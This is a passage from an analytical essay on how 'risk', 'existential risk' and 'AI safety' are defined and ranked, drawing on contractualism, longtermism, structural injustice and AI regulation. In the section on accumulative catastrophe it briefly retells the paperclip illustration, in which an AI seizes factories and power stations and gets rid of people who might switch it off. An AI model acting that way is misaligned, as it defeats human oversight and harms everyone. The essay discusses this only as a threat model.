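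The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test says that officers must check each match by eye and look for other evidence before acting on it. It also says that the government has bought a replacement with settings at which results do not differ significantly between groups. But Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that forces had pressed to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. Critics were concerned with whose faces were wrongly matched.

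More recent results are mixed. Essex police paused their use of live face-recognition cameras after a study found racial bias, but Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* notes that a separate government test of the same technology found differences too small to be statistically significant. Singal's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026) reports that differences between groups persist in the US government's latest tests. In November, police inspectors in Britain reached a similar conclusion about searches of stored photographs, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article. Some investigators did not know that a match is a lead, not evidence, so the manual checks may protect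 people less than the Home Office hopes.

### Four ways to rank hazards

Suppose we know each person's expected loss from a hazard. Call these losses l₁, l₂ and so on up to lₙ. There are at least four ways to turn the list into a ranking:

- Total expected loss is l₁ + l₂ + … + lₙ. It makes no difference who suffers.
- Weighted loss is w₁l₁ + w₂l₂ + … + wₙlₙ, where people who are worse off get a larger weight (w). A prioritarian would use something like this.
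- Loss to the worst-affected group is the highest average loss in any group.
- The strongest individual claim is the largest single loss on the list, however many people share it.

Economists often base the weights on income:

w = (average income / the person's income)^η

If η is 1, someone with a third of the average income gets a weight of 3. If η is 0, everyone gets a weight of 1, so the weighted sum equals the unweighted total. We can't determine η from the data, because it depends on how much priority we think the poor should have.

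The third method depends on how we draw the groups. If we sort the people in *Gender Shades* by sex alone, Microsoft's highest error rate is 10.7%, for women. If we sort them by skin type alone, it is 12.9%. The 20.8% figure appears only when we sort by both.

### Scanlon's individual claims

The fourth method comes from the contractualism of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who holds that an act is right if it is permitted by a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only because of what it does to them, and they can't pool their objections.

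In *AI and Structural Injustice*, Himmelreich and Lim retell one of Scanlon's cases. Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station, and we can spare him an hour of terrible pain only by interrupting the broadcast of a football match that millions are watching. If we add up the viewers' pleasure, it will outweigh Jones's pain when the audience is large enough. On Scanlon's view, the size of the audience doesn't matter, because no viewer stands to lose nearly as much as Jones does.

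The theory is harder to apply when nobody knows who will be harmed. Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, imagines a million people, exactly one of whom will die of a disease unless they all take a pill that causes nausea. Contractualists disagree about how to count the claims:

- Ex ante ("before the event"), we compare people's prospects. Each person would rather accept a one-in-a-million chance of death than feel sick, so everyone has a complaint against the pill.
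- Ex post ("after the event"), we look at what will happen to someone, whoever it turns out to be. One person will die without the pill, and death is much worse than nausea, so we should hand it out.

*On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that the first approach has implications that contractualists would find very hard to accept, and recommends the second.

Curran argues that the choice makes little difference for catastrophes. Suppose we can either cure Arthur, who is otherwise almost certain to die, or protect 100 million people who each have a 0.005% chance of dying. If their risks are independent, about 5,000 of them will die, and ex post those 5,000 have claims as strong as Arthur's. But if either all of them will die or none will, there is no outcome in which 5,000 people die. Each of the 100 million has a complaint of death discounted by 99.995%, which is weaker than Arthur's claim.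 Curran thinks the dangers from supervolcanoes, asteroids and uncontrolled AI all have this all-or-nothing form.

Suppose a volcano has a 0.05% chance of killing everyone in a city of 10 million, and a government can either protect the city or pay to treat one dying patient, Donald. Protecting the city would prevent 5,000 expected deaths, but contractualism seems to require the government to treat Donald. Curran admits this is hard to accept and considers two replies.

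One option is to judge whole programmes of disaster prevention instead of single projects. A programme that protected 10,000 such cities from independent eruptions would have about a 99% chance of saving at least one of them, so we could confidently expect it to save lives. But someone could then justify a useless project by attaching it to a successful programme.

Curran's other reply is that the volcano project has a low chance of saving anyone only because an eruption is unlikely in any given period. We know that evacuation plans work, and the longer we wait, the more likely we are to need them. Attempts to influence the very distant future have a low chance of success because we don't know what would work, and waiting longer doesn't help. AI could resemble either case. If a catastrophe might happen within decades and engineers know how to make it less likely, people alive today have the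 same sort of claim as the people living near the volcano. If nobody knows what would help, people's claims to any particular project are much weaker.

### Two invented hazards

Hazard A is a program that a government uses to check benefit claims. Each year 100,000 poor people apply, and the program wrongly rejects 10,000 of them. It always rejects people with irregular work records, so officials could find out in advance whom it will reject. Hazard B is an AI system that might kill all 8 billion people.

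To compare the two, we need to say how bad a wrongful rejection is. Suppose a death counts as 1 and a rejection as 0.005, so that 200 rejections are as bad as one death. (Some readers will think 0.005 is far too low, and others will object to assigning any number at all.) Suppose also that the poorest tenth of the world's people, who include all the applicants, get a weight of 3 and everyone else a weight of 1. The average weight of B's victims is then 1.2.

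| Ranking by | Hazard A, per year | Hazard B at 1 in 1,000 a year | Hazard B at 1 in 100 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expected loss | 50 | 8 million | 80 |
| Weighted loss | 150 | 9.6 million | 96 |
| Average loss in the worst-affected group | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.00000001 |
| Strongest individual claim | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.00000001 |

At 1 in 1,000, B causes 8 million expected deaths a year. It exposes each person to ten times the risk that the regulator of the imaginary chemical plant allowed, and over fifty years each would have about a 5% chance of being killed by it. The first three methods put B ahead of A. The fourth puts A first, because the people with irregular work records are certain to lose their benefits. But under that method each of 8 billion people still has a serious complaint about B, so none of these methods justifies dismissing B as unimportant.

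At 1 in 100 million, B causes 80 expected deaths a year, still more than the equivalent of 50 deaths from A's rejections. But the risk to each person is now negligible. Weighting puts A first, and the last two methods do too, by a factor of at least 50,000.

We can also work out how likely B must be to rank above A:

| Ranking by | B ranks above A if its yearly probability is more than |
|---|---|
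| Total expected loss | 1 in 160 million |
| Weighted loss | 1 in 64 million |
| Average loss in the worst-affected group | 1 in 2,000 |
| Strongest individual claim | 1 in 200 |

If B's probability is above 1 in 200 or below 1 in 160 million, all four methods give the same answer, so it makes no difference how people define the greater risk. Between those figures, the definition matters a great deal. The importance of the definition therefore depends on B's probability, which people already disagree about.

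Ben's one-in-ten chance of extinction within thirty years is about 1 in 285 a year. At that probability, only the strongest individual claim puts A first. Ana's estimate is less than 1 in 30 million a year, so for her the last two methods clearly put A first, while the first two could put either hazard first. Even if Ana persuaded Ben to accept her favourite method, they might still rank the hazards differently because their forecasts differ so much.

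The tables compare the hazards but not the cost of reducing them. If a programmer could fix the benefits software in a week, then under any of these methods the government should do that first.

### Injustice as something other than a loss

Many people in AI ethics would object to these tables whatever the numbers were. They don't think injustice is a quantity of loss, so they don't think a larger loss elsewhere can outweigh it.

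One version of this view treats rights as constraints. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that rights limit what we may do to people, and that respect for rights isn't a good to maximise. A sheriff may not frame an innocent man to prevent a riot in which a mob would kill two others, even though fewer innocent people would die. Likewise, if the applicants in the example have a right to their benefits, the government wrongs each person it rejects, and spending the money on preventing a catastrophe doesn't excuse it.

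Constraints of this kind limit what a government may do, but they are less helpful when it has to divide a budget between dangers that other people create. They also apply to hazard B, since a company that gambles with everyone's lives may be violating 8 billion people's rights. If every risk violated a right, nobody would be allowed to drive, so anyone who holds this view has to say how large a risk must be to violate one. Whether hazard B is large enough then depends on its disputed probability. Nozick also left open whether we may break a constraint to prevent a catastrophe.

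The philosopher Iris Marion Young developed the idea of structural injustice, which can occur even if nobody violates anyone's rights. In an example that Himmelreich and Lim retell, Sandy, a single mother, has to leave her apartment because a developer bought the building. She can't afford to live near her job, so she finds a place 45 minutes away and spends her savings on a car to commute. Her new landlord then asks for three months' rent in advance, which she no longer has, and she and her children face homelessness. The developer, the landlords and the bank may all have treated her decently and obeyed the law. Her trouble comes from the structure they all act within, which for Young includes rules, habits, the distribution of resources, and buildings and roads.

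Himmelreich and Lim apply this to a program that hospitals used to find patients who needed extra care. Its designers used medical costs to measure need. The program predicted costs accurately for both Black and white patients, but American hospitals spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program underestimated how much care Black patients needed. This could happen without the designers intending any harm. One such program may do little damage by itself, but the same people often face many small disadvantages, and the total can be large.

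Himmelreich and Lim think that counting harms and benefits is sometimes useful but misses some wrongs. For example, an employer might secretly track what its employees eat and how much they exercise, then use AI to serve them healthier lunches. The employees would be better off, but most people would still object.

A defender of the tables could count secret surveillance as a loss because it violates a right, but they would have to decide how wrong it is before they could assign it points. Himmelreich and Lim point out that any rule for weighing harms needs deeper principles, which people in a diverse society are likely to dispute. This is true, but their own approach has the same problem, because they need a theory of justice to identify unjust social structures.

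### Extinction as a test case

Extinction is equitable in Keeney's sense, and it would not score badly on a measure of inequality between groups either. Someone who cared only about equality would even have to call extinction in one respect better than the present.

Hardly anyone in AI ethics thinks this way. Someone who prioritizes the worst off has a strong reason to prevent extinction, since the poorest people would die along with everyone else. Structural injustice may also help explain how a catastrophe could happen. Engineers, investors and officials could each follow the normal rules of their jobs and together build something that kills people who never had a say in it, much as Sandy's landlords and bank together left her without a home.

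An asteroid is a harder case for a view based only on injustice. If an asteroid killed everyone, nobody would have treated anyone unjustly, but it would still be terrible. So people who care about injustice must also care about losses that aren't unjust. They can accept this and still give a present injustice priority over a very unlikely catastrophe.

A similar difference in emphasis appears in two texts compared by Oldenburg and Papyshev, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, and the research philosophy of DAIR. MIRI presents safety and human survival as the core values, and believes all of humanity would lose from uncontrolled AI. DAIR wants technology to serve marginalised communities and people to be able to refuse a harmful system even when engineers could build it. The two aims are compatible, since nobody can build a just society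 after human extinction. But we can't infer from one document per organisation how its members would choose if they could fund only one aim.

### Future generations

So far the tables have counted only people who are alive now. Longtermists argue that this leaves out most of what extinction would destroy.

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked us to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the survivors of the first could rebuild and have descendants for millions of years.

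Bostrom put numbers on the idea in 2013. He estimated that the Earth could support at least 10 million billion (10¹⁶) future lives of ordinary length, so that reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸, or 100 million lives.

If we count those future people, B's total expected loss is enormous at either probability. At 1 in 100 million a year, it would be about 100 million lives instead of 80. B's loss would exceed A's unless B's probability were below 1 in 200 trillion, which is far lower than anyone could hope to establish.

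The philosopher Toby Ord makes a related case in *The Precipice* (2020). He argues that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and could have a very long and good future if it survives. He also gives reasons for protecting humanity's future that don't depend on adding up future lives, such as what we owe to earlier generations who handed their achievements on to us.

Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, argues that longtermism conflicts with plausible doubts about adding up different people's claims. Curran separates the claim that the options that most improve the prospects of people in the far future often do the most expected good from the claim that we often have a duty to choose those options. A contractualist can accept the first and deny the second, because each future person's prospects improve by only a tiny amount.

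### Thorstad's three mistakes

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) that people who calculate the value of reducing existential risk often confuse cumulative risk with the risk in one period, ignore background risk and neglect population dynamics.

Cumulative risk is the risk over the whole future, and a small change in it can require a huge change in the risk per century. Suppose humanity could last a billion years, or 10 million centuries. To have even a 1-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, it would have to keep the risk of extinction to about 1 in 540,000 in every century. Reducing cumulative risk by a millionth of a percentage point may therefore be harder than it sounds.

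Background risk is the danger that remains in later centuries. If we prevent extinction now, something else may kill our descendants soon afterwards. Suppose the risk is r in every century, including this one. On average, humanity will survive (1 − r)/r centuries. If we remove this century's risk completely, the average rises to 1/r, and the gain is

1/r − (1 − r)/r = 1 century.

The gain is one century whatever r is. At a risk of 20% per century, the average rises from 4 centuries to 5, and at 1% it rises from 99 to 100. A century of human life is worth a great deal, but far less than Bostrom's figure. A longtermist can't increase the gain by being more pessimistic about every century, although many people assume that a higher risk makes prevention more valuable.

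The calculation changes if Ord is right that the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 1 in 10,000 in each later century. Removing this century's risk would then add 2,000 centuries to the average, raising it from 8,000 to 10,000. Much of the argument for longtermism therefore depends on a forecast about how safe later centuries will be, which is at least as hard to check as one about AI.

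Population dynamics matter because a planet may have fewer people than it could support. If couples keep having fewer than two children on average, the population will shrink even if there is plenty of room. Thorstad thinks correcting all three mistakes substantially lowers the value of preventing extinction, perhaps by enough to threaten the longtermist case.

### Gebru and Torres on the ideologies behind AI

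Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres object to longtermism on other grounds. In a 2024 article, they group it with transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism and effective altruism under the acronym TESCREAL. They argue that these movements share ideas and members, have roots in twentieth-century eugenics, and have inspired the race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do almost any intellectual task). In their view, the people who warn about the technology and the people who build it often want the same distant utopia. They also argue that talk of benefiting all humanity helps companies avoid responsibility for the workers and minorities they harm today.

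We might learn from this history whose interests these movements tend to overlook. If a theory allows 10¹⁶ possible people to outweigh any number of poor people alive now, it's reasonable to ask who finds it attractive and who would lose out if people acted on it. But a belief with ugly origins can still be true, and even if every longtermist had inherited the idea from a eugenicist, that wouldn't help us determine whether B's probability is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100 million.

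Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on the history. A system meant to do everything has no defined purpose against which engineers can test it, so nobody can show that it is safe. They would rather people built systems for specific, well-defined tasks. Many AI safety researchers could accept that argument and still worry about extinction.

### Concern for people now alive

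Someone can reject longtermism and still think AI catastrophe is one of the world's most important problems, if there is a substantial chance that it will kill people alive today.

Suppose B's probability is 1 in 1,000 a year, and a $10 billion programme would reduce one year's risk by 1%. The programme would prevent 80,000 expected deaths at $125,000 each, far less than the Environmental Protection Agency's figure of about $8 million. The calculation leaves out future generations and utopia. Refuting Bostrom's arithmetic would not change it, and neither would proving everything Gebru and Torres say about the origins of longtermism.

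If B's probability is 1 in 100 million a year, the same programme would prevent 0.8 expected deaths at $12.5 billion each, and only the value of future lives could justify it. If preventing a death is worth $8 million, the programme is worth its cost when B's probability is above about 1 in 64,000 a year. People who give higher estimates don't need longtermism to justify the programme, so a critic who wants to persuade them has to argue that the probability is lower or that the money wouldn't reduce the risk enough. The assumption that $10 billion would remove 1% of the risk may be the easiest to challenge, because nobody has a record of successes and failures from which to estimate it.

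## Proposals to redefine "existential risk" and "AI safety"

Some people in the AI dispute want to redefine its main terms, so that "existential risk" includes harms AI is already causing, for example, or "AI safety" includes research on biased hiring software. If they and their opponents disagreed only about the words, Chalmers's elimination test would show that the dispute was verbal. But people rarely argue this hard over a label unless they think the choice has consequences.

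### Arguing about what a word should mean

Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, imagine two cooks, Oscar and Callie, who have both just tasted a pot of chili. Oscar says it's spicy and Callie says it isn't. They agree about how it tastes, and each is right by their own standard of spiciness. But cooks tend to stop adding spice once they have agreed to call a dish spicy, so it matters whose standard they use. Plunkett and Sundell call this kind of argument a metalinguistic negotiation. It has three features:

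- The two people's statements, taken literally, are consistent with each other.
- They are consistent because the two people mean different things by the same word.
- The two people still disagree, because each wants both of them to use the word in their own way.

Suppose instead that a visitor asks what counts as tall in some country, and two locals give different answers. The locals disagree about how people there already use the word, so the visitor could find out who is right by listening. Oscar and Callie can't settle their argument that way, because they are deciding what the standard will be.

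Disputes over definitions can have much higher stakes than the chili example. One person says that waterboarding is torture, using the United Nations definition, which covers severe physical or mental suffering inflicted to punish someone or get information. Another says that it isn't, using a former US Justice Department definition, which required pain on the level of death, organ failure or lasting damage to an important bodily function. Both may be right by their own definitions, but which one the government adopts matters a great deal to a prisoner.

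Plunkett and Sundell also separate the topic of an argument from the motive for having it. Martha and George argue about whether Subarus are good cars because they have to choose a car, but the topic is still Subarus. Similarly, two people might argue about the meaning of "existential risk" because they disagree about who should get research money, and they could agree on the meaning but still disagree about the money.

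Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, objects that such negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. This seems right for AI. Two grant officers who define every term the same way can still disagree about whether wrongful arrests matter more than a small chance of extinction. Two editors might argue about putting "AI safety" in a journal's title only because one of them thinks it will confuse librarians. A dispute over a word is therefore a reason to ask what each person wants the word for, but it doesn't prove that their values differ.

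### Is "risk" an essentially contested concept?

Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, thought that some arguments about words never end and are reasonable anyway. He imagined a championship in a game like skittles, with no points and no referee. One team specialises in speed, another in direction, another in spin. "The champions" means the team that plays the game best, and each team's supporters sincerely apply it to their own. No rule can tell them how much speed is worth compared with direction. Gallie thought that "art", "democracy" and "social justice" work in roughly this way, and he listed seven conditions for such a concept:

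| Gallie's condition | "Risk" | "AI safety" |
|---|---|---|
| The word credits someone with a valued achievement | No | Yes |
| The achievement has several parts | It has parts, such as probability, severity and consent | Yes |
| People can reasonably rank the parts differently | Yes | Yes |
| New circumstances can change what counts, in ways nobody can predict | Probably | Yes |
| Each side knows that others use the word differently, and defends its own use against theirs | Sometimes | Yes |
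| All sides trace their use back to the same admired example | No obvious one | Doubtful |
| Competition between the uses helps the achievement to develop | Unclear | Unclear |

"Risk" fails Gallie's first condition because a risk isn't an achievement. Later writers usually allow words of condemnation too, such as "genocide", but "risk" would qualify on those terms only if it is evaluative. Gallie suspected that no concept that merely describes nature could meet his conditions. A probabilist will say that "risk" is such a concept, while a contextualist will say that it is partly about fairness and consent. Thompson and Dean compare "risk" with "justice" and "truth", which philosophers have contested for centuries, but admit that most writers on risk adopt one conception without mentioning any others.

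The sixth condition, that people who use a concept share an example to live up to, is harder for "risk" to meet. Gallie needed it to distinguish a contested concept from a confused one, because people without a shared example may simply be talking about different things. An insurer pricing a policy and a campaigner objecting to a waste dump have no common model of how to use "risk" well. "Risk" therefore probably isn't essentially contested in Gallie's sense, and people who use it can be expected to say what they mean. "AI safety" comes closer to being essentially contested.

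### Existential for whom?

Buolamwini applies "x-risk" to the "excoded", her word for people whom AI systems harm or endanger. A program might excode someone by denying them a loan or medical treatment. She also includes structural violence, the harm institutions do when they keep people from getting what they need to live.

This proposal has some merit. A patient who dies because a program underestimated how ill she was has lost her entire existence, and humanity's survival does not help her. The term "x-risk" also has prestige among some funders and officials, so applying it to her case might get it the attention they now give to superintelligence.

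Under Buolamwini's usage, "existential risk" would cover a rejected loan, a patient's death and human extinction. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, criticise her for moving between lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence without clearly separating them. Anyone who adopted her usage would need a new term for extinction, such as "species risk". The change of vocabulary would leave her disagreement with Yudkowsky unchanged, because he could agree that the excoded face existential risks and still argue that species risk should come first, while she could still regard species risk as hypothetical.

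Singh and Vale, in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, an essay for the AI Now Institute's lexicon of alternative ways to talk about AI, make a more ambitious argument. They say that rich countries develop AI by extracting labour and resources from poorer ones, and that this may already be creating existential hazards there. They give three kinds of example:

- Military: rich countries build partly autonomous weapons and use them mostly in places such as the Middle East and the Horn of Africa, where they have killed civilians.
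- Economic: chatbots threaten call centres in countries such as the Philippines. According to a news report they cite, companies used bots less than 10% of the time before the Covid pandemic and almost 25% of the time by 2021.
- Environmental: poorer countries supply many of the minerals for AI hardware and receive much of the electronic waste.

Singh and Vale's best point is that the size of a disaster depends on who is exposed and how vulnerable they are, as well as on the hazard. If half of a country's call centres close, the workers may manage fairly well if they have unemployment insurance, but may go hungry if they don't. A researcher who studies only the technology will miss this difference.

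They also say that these dangers match the predicted AI catastrophes in magnitude and moral significance. Their examples don't show this, because they describe deaths and serious hardship but no population that is about to disappear. Their use of "existential risk" would make sense if a whole population were in danger of disappearing. For example, if a mine that supplies chip factories were poisoning the only river of a people of 5,000 with their own language, it would literally threaten that people's existence. We could call this an existential risk without redefining the term, as long as we said whose existence we meant.

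Singh and Vale also make an argument that keeps the usual definition. Bostrom counts as an existential catastrophe a future in which humanity develops its technology fully but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". Singh and Vale suggest that avoiding a hostile superintelligence at the cost of ecological collapse and widespread misery would fit that description. Longtermists should take this argument seriously because it uses their own standard. But the flaw has to be irremediable. Colonial patterns of trade have lasted for centuries, but that doesn't make them permanent, so Singh and Vale would have to show that AI could make them so. Their opponents may well doubt this, but a disagreement about the future would be much more useful than one about who gets to define the term.

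### How small disruptions could add up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) also keeps the usual definition of existential risk, under which a loss short of extinction counts only if it is permanent. But she wants to change the usual picture of how AI would cause such a catastrophe.

In a decisive catastrophe, a single superintelligent system does the damage quickly. The standard illustration is an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible, which seizes the world's factories and power stations and gets rid of the people who might switch it off. An accumulative catastrophe happens more like this:

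1. Several AI systems, built for different purposes, each cause a limited disruption. One floods the news with fakes, and another puts clerks out of work.
2. Each disruption spreads through the parts of society connected to it. Unemployed clerks pay less tax, for example, and may lose faith in the government.
3. The disruptions make one another worse, sometimes in a loop. A government watches its citizens more closely, they resist, and it responds with more surveillance.
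4. The institutions that normally repair damage get weaker, so society recovers less fully from each new shock.
5. Something happens that a healthier society would have survived.
6. One system after another fails, and people can't rebuild them.

In Kasirzadeh's own scenario, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and people can no longer tell real news from fake. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Nobody trusts official announcements, so governments struggle to organise repairs, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

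Her hypothesis depends heavily on step 3, as an invented calculation shows. Suppose a major shock to a healthy society has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a permanent collapse. AI disruptions could raise that chance by adding to it or by multiplying it:

| Disruptions | Chance of collapse if each one adds 2 in 100,000 | Chance of collapse if each one triples it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
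| One | 3 in 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 |
| Five | 11 in 100,000 | 243 in 100,000 |

The columns are identical for a single disruption, so researchers who study disruptions one at a time cannot tell which column is right. If disruptions multiply the danger, removing one of the five lowers the chance of collapse by 162 in 100,000, which is 81 times the reduction from removing the same disruption if it were the only one. Research on detecting fake videos might then be some of the most valuable research on existential risk.

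Kasirzadeh's proposal is attractive mainly because it connects social harms with existential risk. She cites a 2023 interview in which Hinton said that Gebru's concerns were different from his and not "existentially serious". If social harms can compound into an existential catastrophe, it is a mistake to separate the two, and the people who study each have a common interest in finding out how that happens. Kasirzadeh recommends both central control of the most advanced AI, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, and a network of separate bodies to watch for disruptions building up, as financial regulators do with risks to the banking system.

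Kasirzadeh's proposal makes it harder to say which catastrophes are due to AI. If fake news, a drought and bad government together bring down a country, someone has to decide how much of the collapse to attribute to AI. She also says that only some social harms have existential implications, and she leaves the thresholds for later work to establish. A wrongful arrest may make no difference to the survival of civilisation, but it still wrongs the person arrested, and people in AI ethics may not want the case for helping that person to depend on a theory of collapse.

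Permanence is the hardest thing for Kasirzadeh to establish. Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and that Covid-19 showed how fast a local crisis can become a global one. This is a good reason to think that a collapse would spread, but not that the survivors could never recover. Someone could therefore accept all of her terminology and still put the chance of an accumulative catastrophe close to zero, though historians and modellers could investigate that disagreement.

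### Reserving "existential" for extinction

Swoboda and colleagues instead propose a narrower meaning, in which "existential risk" refers primarily to the risk of extinction, because most of the current debate is about extinction. They acknowledge that philosophers such as Ord also count a permanent collapse or an inescapable dystopia as existential. They find that people on both sides of the debate use the terms loosely. Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere and a critic of the focus on existential risk, treats "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" as the same thing. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who takes such risks very seriously, appears to do the same with "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat".

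Specifying which outcomes "existential risk" covers would prevent some pointless arguments. Suppose one expert puts existential risk from AI at 10%, meaning a 2% chance of extinction and an 8% chance of permanent dictatorship. Another puts it at 2%, counting only extinction. A journalist would report that the first expert is five times as worried, although the two may agree on the probability of each outcome.

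The drawback is that two very different kinds of disaster would be in the same category. A world dictatorship that lasts a million years would no longer count as existential, just as a war from which humanity recovers in fifty years does not. Anyone who shares Parfit's concern for future generations will think the dictatorship belongs with extinction. Most of Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophes would also be excluded if a few million people survived. A separate term such as "permanent collapse" would solve this problem if people used it.

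Buolamwini could accept the proposal and give up only a word. She could still say that AI is killing patients now and that these deaths deserve attention before extinction does, and the same people would still disagree with her.

### Should "AI safety" cover every harm?

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI systems. This definition would include research on bias, privacy and misinformation.

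They think many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but don't follow it in practice. They explain this by distinguishing the manifest concept, which people believe they are using, from the operative concept, which determines how they actually apply a word. Wikipedia's article on AI safety, for example, defines the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences of AI, then adds that it is particularly concerned with existential risks. Researchers often treat work on bias as marginal to the field or outside it.

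Harding and Kirk-Giannini then ask which concept would be best to have. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A good concept of AI safety should explain what the field's typical research has in common, and it should help to reduce harm from AI.
2. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and much of it has no special connection with catastrophe. A language model can produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, namely what was in its training data.
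3. So a concept restricted to future catastrophes leaves out much of the field's typical research.
4. A field that follows the restricted concept will give low priority to other projects, even when they would prevent more harm.
5. So the broad concept is better on both counts.

They draw some practical conclusions. Researchers on both kinds of harm should publish in the same places, AI companies shouldn't have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and funders should consider projects that never mention catastrophe. If work on catastrophes really does prevent the most harm, it will still come first. (They suspect that it doesn't.)

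Step 4 is the weak one. A heart ward gives low priority to broken legs, and nobody suffers as long as the hospital has another ward for them. Bias researchers already have their own field, so a narrow definition of AI safety does damage only if it cuts them off from money, useful methods or political influence. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the definition affects which experts officials consult, and this is probably their best reason for a merger. But researchers in a merged field would still have to decide how many unfair rejections are as bad as one death, so the two communities would continue their argument as colleagues.

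Their definition also leaves out more of AI ethics than it appears to. They exclude research on who may legitimately hold power over others, on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and on transparency as valuable in itself, because none of these is mainly about reducing harm. An objection to secretly monitoring employees, even when the monitoring makes them healthier, would fall outside the field. The broad definition blurs the difference between harming people and wronging them, which many people in AI ethics consider essential.

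*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) points out that in fields such as defence, "safety" means freedom from intolerable risk, and engineers assess it for a particular system in a particular setting. By that standard, nobody can call an AI model safe in general. Whether the concern is bias or extinction, someone first has to specify how much risk is tolerable and where people will use the model.

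*The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024), an article for the news site Semafor, presents the case for a narrow definition. Yudkowsky told Albergotti that stopping AI from killing everyone and getting banks' AI to lend fairly are different projects and need different names. Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, would rather people named the specific problem, such as deepfakes. Albergotti compares a broad AI safety agency to a workplace safety inspectorate that also had to fight discrimination, retrain workers and cut carbon emissions. There is also a worry that if "AI safety" includes the ethnicity of people in computer-generated pictures, conservatives may come to associate the term with "woke AI" and stop supporting protection against bioweapons.

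These are reasonable points about the division of labour, but the narrow definition blurs the difference between a harm that isn't catastrophic and one that has nothing to do with safety. If faulty medical software killed a hundred patients, most people would call that a safety failure, and they would be surprised to hear that it isn't an AI safety failure because too few people died.

Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's work on a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, replies that the broad meaning came first. She says that academics and then technology companies' trust and safety teams worked on safe algorithms with a broad idea of safety, and that others, including the UK government, later tried to narrow it. Albergotti, by contrast, writes that for most of the previous decade a small group worried about catastrophe used the phrase "AI safety", while people working on bias thought of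 themselves as belonging to other fields. Both accounts could be true, if the people Nelson has in mind worked on safety without using that phrase. But "AI safety" has trouble meeting Gallie's sixth condition, because the two sides don't look back to the same founding work.

Yudkowsky suspects that researchers on bias are broadening the term in order to stop work on preventing extinction, while Nelson thinks that some people want to narrow what was always a broad field. Each sees the other side as trying to gain something by changing a word, which is typical of a metalinguistic negotiation. Winning the historical argument wouldn't settle much, because people can keep a word after its original meaning no longer fits, as physicists did with "atom", which originally meant something indivisible.

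Suppose a donor leaves $100 million for "AI safety", and the trustees can't agree on what that means. They could use two names, as Yudkowsky wants, and set up an extinction fund and a fairness fund. A trustee who thinks like him might then want $95 million in the extinction fund, while one who thinks like Nelson might want most of the money in the fairness fund. They would no longer be arguing about what "AI safety" means, but they would still disagree about where more than $45 million should go.

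## Definitions of AI risk in law and government

Legislators usually have to settle on one meaning of "risk", because a company needs to know whether a duty applies to it. Some governments define risk broadly enough to cover a single unfair benefits decision, while others set a threshold of dozens of casualties or a billion dollars of damage. The drafts show what legislators added and removed, which makes it easy to check Fischhoff's claim that defining risk is a political choice.

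### "Risk" in the NIST framework and the EU AI Act

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework for companies in January 2023. NIST defines risk as a "composite measure of an event's probability of occurring" and the size of its consequences. This is close to the engineers' definition, but it includes good consequences as well as bad ones. NIST's examples of harm include damage to one person's civil liberties or economic opportunities, discrimination against a group, and damage to the global financial system. The definition sets no minimum size for the consequences, so it covers both an unfair job rejection and an engineered pandemic.

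In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. This wouldn't require changing the framework's definition of risk, but a company that uses the framework as a checklist might then look for fewer kinds of harm.

The AI Act of 2024, the European Union's main law on AI, defines risk similarly in Article 3, as a "combination of the probability of an occurrence of harm" and the severity of that harm. It doesn't define "harm", but the Act's recitals, which are introductory notes on its purpose, mention physical, psychological, societal and economic harm, as well as harm to fundamental rights.

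The European Parliament's draft of the Act, as reproduced by Digital Policy Alert, also defined "significant risk", which depended partly on whether a harm could affect "a particular group of persons". That phrase would have put concentrated harm into the definition, but the final Article 3 doesn't include it. The Act instead lists high-risk uses, including hiring, policing and access to public benefits. To find out whether its product is high-risk, a company that sells hiring software mostly has to check the list rather than calculate an expected loss.

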